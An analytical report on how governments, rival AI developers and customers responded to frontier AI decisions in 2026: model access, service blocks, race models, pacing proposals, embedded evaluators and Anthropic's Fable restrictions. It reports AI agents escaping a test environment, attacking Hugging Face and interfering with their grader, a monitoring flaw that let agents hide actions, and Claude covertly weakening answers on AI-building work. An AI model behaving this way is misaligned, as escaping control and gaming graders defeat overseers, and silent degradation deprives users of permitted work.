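On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again receive the most powerful models before release. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that the announcement didn't list every model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the first press report of the problem and the first report of its solution. But the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 10 September.

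Narayan had lobbied the US government, and he partly credited a gathering of ministers and AI executives that King Charles hosted in Scotland (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and would need new legislation to get it. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer that had merely lost interest a good reason to cooperate. But if the US government forbade the sharing, the developer would have to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain, and Britain would lose the model either way. The threat of a sales ban might still help,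 since American officials would have to weigh their caution about sharing against their companies' British sales.

The EU's experience suggests that legal power cannot replace good relations. In April, Britain got access to a model that the EU did not, even though Britain had no such power and the EU was due to gain strong powers in August. Expertise seems to have brought access sooner than law did. But neither expertise nor law was enough when the developer's home government objected, and in September neither Britain nor the EU had Mythos 5.1.

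Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest building on Inspect, its free software for testing models, which institutes in several other countries and independent evaluators already use, including some in the United States. Because Inspect is open source, Britain can't cut Americans off from it to gain leverage, but it gives other governments a reason to keep British experts involved.

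### Governments that object to a release

A government can keep a model out of its country much more easily than it can secure access to one. It can order internet providers to block a service and punish businesses that offer it, all without the developer's help.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Citing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the Garante listed its requirements, and OpenAI published clearer notices, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.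 In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, and the company contested the fine.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provoked a wider response. Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in little or no clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Philippines followed a few days later. Britain and the EU opened investigations.

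| Government and product | First formal action | Legal basis | What the company conceded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Order, 30 March 2023 | GDPR | Notices, a right to object, age checks | Service back after 29 days |
| Indonesia, Grok | Block, 10 January 2026 | 2020 regulation on online services | Written commitments on safeguards | Service back after 22 days |
| Malaysia, Grok | Block, 11 January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Additional safeguards | Service back after 12 days |
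| United Kingdom, Grok on X | Investigation, 12 January 2026 | Online Safety Act 2023 | Limits on editing images, two days later | Investigation continued after the change |
| European Union, Grok on X | Proceedings, 26 January 2026 | Digital Services Act | The same limits, already in place | Investigation opened despite the change |

X made its first concession on 9 January, before any of these actions, when it restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned abuse into a premium feature. On 14 January X said that it would stop all users from editing real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block the generation of such images where they were illegal. This change can't be credited to any single government, because it came four days after Indonesia's block, two days after Britain's investigation began, and on the same day that California's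 attorney general announced an investigation. It was incomplete, since Reuters journalists could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people in early February.

Blocking a service brings a result in weeks, while an investigation can take years. The EU opened an earlier case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of 120 million euros, in December 2025. However, a block also takes the whole service away from people who were using it harmlessly.

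### Why some developers yield

A developer can be expected to give way when the concession would cost it less than the business it would otherwise lose. Market size is only part of that calculation, because a small country can have a lot of influence if others are likely to copy it. Malaysia has about 35 million people and can't have mattered much to X's revenue, yet it got an answer in 12 days. Italy is a larger market, but OpenAI had more to fear from the rest of the EU, where the same law applied. Spain's regulator opened its own investigation that April, and the European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

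The difficulty of the concession probably mattered more. OpenAI could easily add the notice, form and age check that the Garante wanted, and it didn't have to retrain its models. Few people at X could have defended the feature that Indonesia and Malaysia objected to, and removing it left the rest of Grok intact. Access to Mythos was harder to grant, because it might expose a dangerous capability and offend the US government. This may be why Malaysia got what it wanted from X in days while the EU needed months to get something from Anthropic, although the EU is a far more valuable market.

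A government can more easily act against a developer that has offices and staff in its country. In February 2026, for example, French prosecutors searched X's premises in Paris. But having no base can also weaken a developer's position. When a company has its main European base in one EU country, that country's regulator normally leads on data protection. OpenAI had no base in the EU in 2023, so Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act without waiting for another country's regulator.

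A company with less to lose may reject a regulator's authority, as DeepSeek did. In January 2025 the Garante asked it about its handling of Italians' data, under the same regulation it had used against OpenAI. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante rejected this answer and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the company had published its model's weights on 20 January, so Italian companies could still run the model on their own computers.

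## Rival developers: copying, free-riding and filling the gap

A developer that withholds its own model can't stop rivals from releasing theirs, just as Italy couldn't recall a DeepSeek model that anyone was free to download. In 2026, OpenAI filled two gaps that Anthropic had left, by accepting the Pentagon's terms and by offering security teams an alternative to Mythos Preview.

When one AI developer shows restraint, rivals sometimes copy it. They can also free-ride, gaining safety or customers from the other company's caution without giving anything up themselves.

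### When one mistaken release is enough

A dangerous release can happen even if every developer means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose N developers each have a model that is in fact too dangerous to release. Each tests its own model and has probability p of wrongly judging it safe. Nobody releases only if all of them judge correctly, so the chance that at least one releases is

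*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If five developers each have a 10% chance of error, all five judge correctly about 59% of the time, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. The developer that releases will usually be one whose tests gave overly optimistic results, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

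If one of the five decided never to release such a model, whatever its tests showed, the chance would fall only from 41% to 34%.

The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which they probably aren't, because developers use similar tests and some of the same outside evaluators. If one flaw in a shared test caused all the errors, the five would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10%. If the shared flaw caused half of each developer's errors, the chance would be about 28%. Shared tests therefore make it less likely that at least one developer releases by mistake, but more likely that all five do.

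Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give more weight to the group's judgement than their own evidence alone would suggest. For example, developers could compare test results before acting. But if each developer had a veto, one overcautious company could keep a useful model from everybody.

### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

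By then a copy was already public. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University computer scientists, released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many other people could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built his own attempted copy in June and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he thought respecting a developer's caution would set a good precedent.

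Leahy's decision made no practical difference once Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the copy was probably not a dangerous mistake of the kind the formula describes. But it shows how easily others can end one company's delay. Few people could now afford to train a frontier model, but the British estimate that open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months suggests that delays are still short.

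### Gan's model of a race

The unilateralist's curse doesn't depend on competition. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition and calculates how much one company's restraint would achieve compared with a rule that bound all of them. The model works as follows:

1. Three developers each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable models. Safety research gets 5%. Each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research.
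2. They start with AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a 50% share for capability research this takes 18 months. Halving the share delays arrival only to about 22 months, because each developer's computing power doubles every six months in the meantime.
3. Every month carries some risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI. That risk is *(danger of the current model + danger of the latest advance) × e^(−S)*, where S is the safety knowledge gained so far. Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it also means spending longer with each dangerous model.
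4. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three. If there is none, one of them wins a commercial prize, and being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.
5. Each developer chooses the share that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

A developer in this position has little reason to wait. Another month's delay reduces the danger for everyone, but the developer counts only its own third of the benefit and falls behind its rivals. Gan calculates that it will wait the extra month only if that lowers cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 8.3 percentage points. A rule that slows all three developers equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, so the month's delay is worthwhile to them jointly if it lowers cumulative hazard by as little as 0.25 points.

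When all three developers race, they put 50% of their computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule that is jointly best for them, they put in 0.06%, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Gan then holds one developer to a lower share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share in response | Catastrophe if one is restrained | Catastrophe if all are | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved by one |
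|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One developer's restraint therefore matters, since cutting the risk from 75% to 57% would be a huge gain. The rivals also slow down a little, because they have one fewer serious competitor. If the prize were smaller, though, they might respond to mild restraint by speeding up.

The restrained developer pays for a benefit that goes mostly to its rivals. Gan's formulas imply that a developer that cut its share to 0.06% would finish about four years after the other two, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. The same formulas give each developer's expected payoff, shown here as a multiple of what it gets when all three race:

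| | Restrained developer | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One slows to 0.06% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| All three slow to 0.06% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

All three would be better off under a common rule, but each would do even better by secretly speeding up while the others followed it.

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize, the growth in computing power and the discount rate, then set the contest's strength so that racing developers would choose a 50% share. The model therefore can't show that competition makes companies race, only how hard it would be for one company to stop the race if competition drives it.

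The result also depends on assuming a high risk. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If it is below about 12%, no strength of contest can explain a 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although their questions weren't specifically about a race at full speed. Gan also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race, which could give them another reason to continue or a reason to divert computing power from research.

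### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and can't respond later if a rival breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. They assume that two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time.

In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop AI. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Both firms are then better off keeping pace than racing each other if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year. In general, the risk has to exceed *(1 − g)(α − β)*, where g is the speed of safety research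 as a fraction of the firms' top speed and α − β is the growth rate of profits when both race.

Restraint also requires that neither firm has a reason to break away. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. Under restraint, a firm that gets ahead pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In that range, a public call to slow down could affect the outcome even though it binds nobody.

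Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its best models for several months, it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so cheating is more tempting. Outside evaluators might help by revealing progress sooner.

Experiments with people give some evidence on how competitors respond to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move paid more and advanced the player 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised that player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

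The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. People took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds that a participant would also choose the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. If both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but that result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and wasn't significant in an analysis that ignored players' opening moves. It also disappeared among participants who had just made an unsafe move.

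These patterns come from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Players' unsafe moves in the game endangered only themselves, whereas a careless AI developer endangers everyone. Still, participants tended to copy each other, which suggests that developers can copy a rival's recklessness, and perhaps its caution too.

### The call to slow down

Many people in the industry already thought that no company could slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

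That month OpenAI also lost control of about 1,200 AI agents, which escaped their test environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to interfere with the system grading them. OpenAI then paused part of its training and its work on its next model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for the slowdown he proposed on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thought researchers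 could learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei didn't promise that it would slow down if its rivals continued, which is consistent with the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.

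### Who agreed, and to what

Rivals responded quickly, but most didn't promise to do anything, and only OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's specific pledge. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and shared his earlier proposal that competitors should test each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his plan for an industry standards body. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

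Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips most of these companies use, thought each company should take responsibility for its own products. If a company isn't confident a product is safe, "then don't release it", he said, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

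President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Each side treated a slowdown as a concession to the other, as one would expect from governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive lead.

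Some critics accepted the danger but distrusted those warning of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that strict rules would burden new companies and protect Anthropic from competition. This is a reasonable worry about a limit that the biggest developers design for themselves, but it doesn't show that the limit would be unnecessary. Amodei had also written that regulation covering every US frontier company would be the most effective method.

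A private agreement to slow down might also be illegal. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids. Another law protects some joint research and standard-setting, but it would only partly protect the companies. So while a developer could admit evaluators without anyone's permission, companies that wanted to slow down together would need the government's involvement, and perhaps a new exemption, at a time when the president opposed the idea.

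### The White House Accord

The government did bring the companies together, though not to slow them down. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump had just adopted for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of oversight to which each company committed itself:

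- controls on its models during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the process

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law eventually.

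Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nadella and several other executives attended the meeting but didn't sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and it doesn't require them to publish their auditors' findings. An outside auditor can also have much less access than an employee.

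Huang and Trump had both opposed Amodei's slowdown, yet both signed the Accord. They could do so because it left out the part they had objected to.

Gan estimates that if such audits led every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if developers didn't respond by shifting even more computing power to capability research. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort lowers the risk to about 4%. The difference between these results depends on Gan's assumptions, but even under other assumptions, an audit can make each advance safer without removing the reward for getting there first.

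### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began carrying out its pledge on 18 September, when it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. The Straits Times reports that each company expected to invest at least a billion dollars over five years. Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly, though it said money for evaluators should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

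On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it earns some of its revenue by helping companies adopt AI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative has criticized its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

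METR's evaluators had much stronger rights from the start. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The evaluators could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their conclusions, and METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hid. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

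Anthropic seems to have given up some control to reach these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable power over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that began by reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic still decides which evaluators to admit.

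### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluators before Amodei made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the public saw only a broad summary of the researchers' 61-page report.

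On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo are the easiest to compare with what Anthropic gave METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News) describe Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
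| What they can examine | Roughly what internal risk teams can, with a few exceptions | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for particular models and periods |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only with employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence shown |
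| Using what employees say | No special rule announced | Only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

METR's new role at OpenAI is also narrower than its role at Anthropic, because the first stage covers only one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and the commentator Mowshowitz (known as thezvi) compares this arrangement to contract work.

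Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought talking with staff was important because it shows outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

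Altman had promised employee-like access, and the agreements fall well short of it. Outside evaluators may speak only to approved staff about a few agreed questions, a restriction few employees face. The agreements still improve on the summer's pilot. METR and Redwood had not been free to disclose redactions in their own way, whereas Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI agreed not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Mowshowitz also welcomes the agreements but says they don't meet Altman's commitment.

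### Anthropic's own acceleration

METR was measuring Anthropic's rate of progress while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Anthropic had agreed to the study before the essay, and McCandlish's statement, reprinted by ETV Bharat, described it as separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. METR's researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's full range for the increase as 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the confidence interval from benchmark scores alone.

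METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. The benchmarks might also exaggerate the improvement, since they measure tasks whose answers are easy to check.

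METR's estimate supports one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown, but it also shows how far his own company was from slowing down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, around the time of the essay or after it. Amodei had said that pacing wouldn't mean halting training, so this did not breach his proposal. METR's estimate is also an average over a year, so it can't show whether the company slowed down in the few weeks after 12 September. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

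### Why rivals copied the evaluators but not the slowdown

OpenAI copied the pledge to admit evaluators, then carried out a weaker version of it. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted a milder form of outside review through the Accord. Neither the rivals' endorsements nor the Accord limited any developer's speed.

The best explanation for this pattern is that developers prefer steps that require little sacrifice. Praising an essay requires almost none, so it is poor evidence of a company's reliability. Evaluators are a moderate expense and might leak secrets. A developer that slows down could lose its place at the frontier after promising enormous sums for computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone had made computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August. OpenAI's November terms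 fit the same explanation on a smaller scale, because the company kept control over the conversations and evidence most likely to embarrass it or help a competitor.

Public pressure helps to explain the timing. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed people, and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic scientist, had resigned days before the essay, warning that the companies might lose control of what they were building. California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents involving a loss of control, in the same week that the company announced its four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But pressure probably wasn't the main influence on what companies copied, since OpenAI was the most criticised developer and offered less access than Anthropic.

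The government widened the agreement but lowered the standard. Altman made his pledge 17 days before the Accord, so the White House can't have prompted it. The Accord did bring in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not joined Amodei's call. It may also have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep. In November the company said its assessments supported its commitments under the Accord but, according to Mowshowitz, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

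First steps that demand little of a company can still lead to broader oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older methods of oversight and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for others. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among banks and became law later. Embedded evaluators could develop in the same way and make a slowdown easier to negotiate, since a company is more likely to hold back if it can find out whether its rivals are doing the same. METR's report on Anthropic comes closest so far to providing the information a slowdown agreement would need. Competitors could learn from it that Anthropic had sped up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they would have needed to check by how much.

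## Customers, users and the public: complaint, exit and workarounds

A rival developer can respond to a decision it dislikes by releasing a different model, but customers and users have to choose among the models on offer. If a developer changes a model or its terms, they can complain, leave, put up with the change or find a way round it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when a company or other organisation they deal with gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and trying to change the organisation's behaviour "voice". Voice includes complaints, negotiation and public protest. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, and so more likely to complain first.

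One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with it. He suggested that competition had made the problem worse. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the railway could afford to lose them because the government covered its losses. So exit, meaning customers leaving, puts pressure on an organisation only if the organisation needs the revenue, and exit can remove the people whose complaints would have been most useful.

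Switching costs affect which option people choose. Suppose a software company is planning for the next year, and a developer's new rule costs it $5,000 a month. It could move to another developer's slightly worse model, which would cost it $1,000 a month in lost quality. Or it could complain, which would take $5,000 of staff time and have a 25% chance of getting the rule withdrawn at once.

| Response | Expected cost over a year if switching costs $40,000 | Expected cost over a year if switching costs $10,000 |
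|---|---|---|
| Put up with the rule | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Complain and stay | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Leave | $52,000 | $22,000 |

When switching is hard, the company should complain. When it is easy, perhaps because the company already uses a second supplier, it should leave unless a complaint has more than a 72% chance of success. But a developer has more reason to listen to customers it knows can leave easily, so easy switching also makes complaints more likely to work.

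A contract with a minimum spend makes leaving more expensive, but it often comes with an account manager and a renewal date, which make negotiating easier. Users attached to a particular model gain little by leaving, even if it costs them almost nothing, because they think no other model is like it.

Hirschman's scheme has no separate place for evasion. A user who gets round a restriction keeps the product and escapes the decision, so they have little reason to complain or leave.

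How a developer can satisfy people also depends on what they object to. If they dislike a rule's content, the developer can withdraw the rule, and if they dislike being surprised, it can give more warning. If they think the developer had no right to decide, it can satisfy them only by giving up some control.

### A limit that users couldn't see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page technical report. According to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the company would now weaken Claude's answers, without telling the user, to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

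AI researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that some critics worried about the effect on academic work, including attempts to measure the model's capabilities.

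The secrecy was especially harmful because people can't complain or leave over a problem they haven't noticed. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was too hard for Claude or Anthropic had weakened the reply. Anthropic had disclosed that the policy existed, but only in a report that few customers would read to the end, and hadn't told users when the policy affected them.

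Anthropic reversed the secrecy a day later and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to details reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did, and software connected directly to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it and it has to be sturdier, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Researchers would now know when a request was refused, but they probably also had more requests refused.

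Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Anthropic had addressed the objection that was easiest to satisfy, but it did not change its position on whether it should decide who may use Claude to build AI. On Raz's account, the restriction has authority over researchers only to the extent that it keeps them from speeding up a dangerous technology, since they have no reason to protect Anthropic's lead.

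### Who holds the records

Business customers had a different complaint, about Anthropic's rule that it would keep their Fable 5 records for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule covered their prompts and Claude's answers on every platform that offered the model. Some businesses previously had "zero data retention", under which Anthropic didn't store this material. Anthropic argued that a skilled attacker can spread a task across many sessions and accounts, so recognising the attack requires records that cover a longer period.

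Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the new models because letting Anthropic store their data would break privacy rules. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of them. In August OpenAI announced a system for detecting misuse of its frontier models without keeping customers' prompts.

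Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design the company worked out with more than 100 customers. Anthropic had talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and to every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

| | June rule | September alternative |
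|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic | In the customer's own cloud account, if it wishes |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic | The customer, if it wishes |
| Who follows up a warning | Anthropic | The customer's staff |
| Automated monitoring over time | Required | Required |

Willing's headline overstates the change by saying that Anthropic dropped its requirement. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period, and the alternative was still reaching customers in phases. Until they received it, eligible companies could use the Fable models for internal work without any retention, but Anthropic could withdraw that permission. The Stack more accurately says that Anthropic still monitors how customers use its models, but customers control where the data is stored.

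Anthropic says most of these customers understood why it wanted the records. It has an interest in saying so, but the customers' requests support the claim. They asked to hold the data themselves, and there is little sign that they wanted monitoring to end. They objected to what the rule required because it conflicted with their duties to regulators and clients, but they seem to have accepted that a developer may check for misuse.

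Customers had a strong bargaining position once OpenAI offered an alternative. Anthropic lost sales while regulated firms stayed away, whereas the AI researchers who protested in June could mainly damage its reputation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also credits customers' feedback for a pricing change that the company expected to cut typical costs by 25%. But most of the organisations Anthropic names as taking part in the design are large. A small clinic with the same legal problem could benefit from the result but probably had no part in the talks.

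### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

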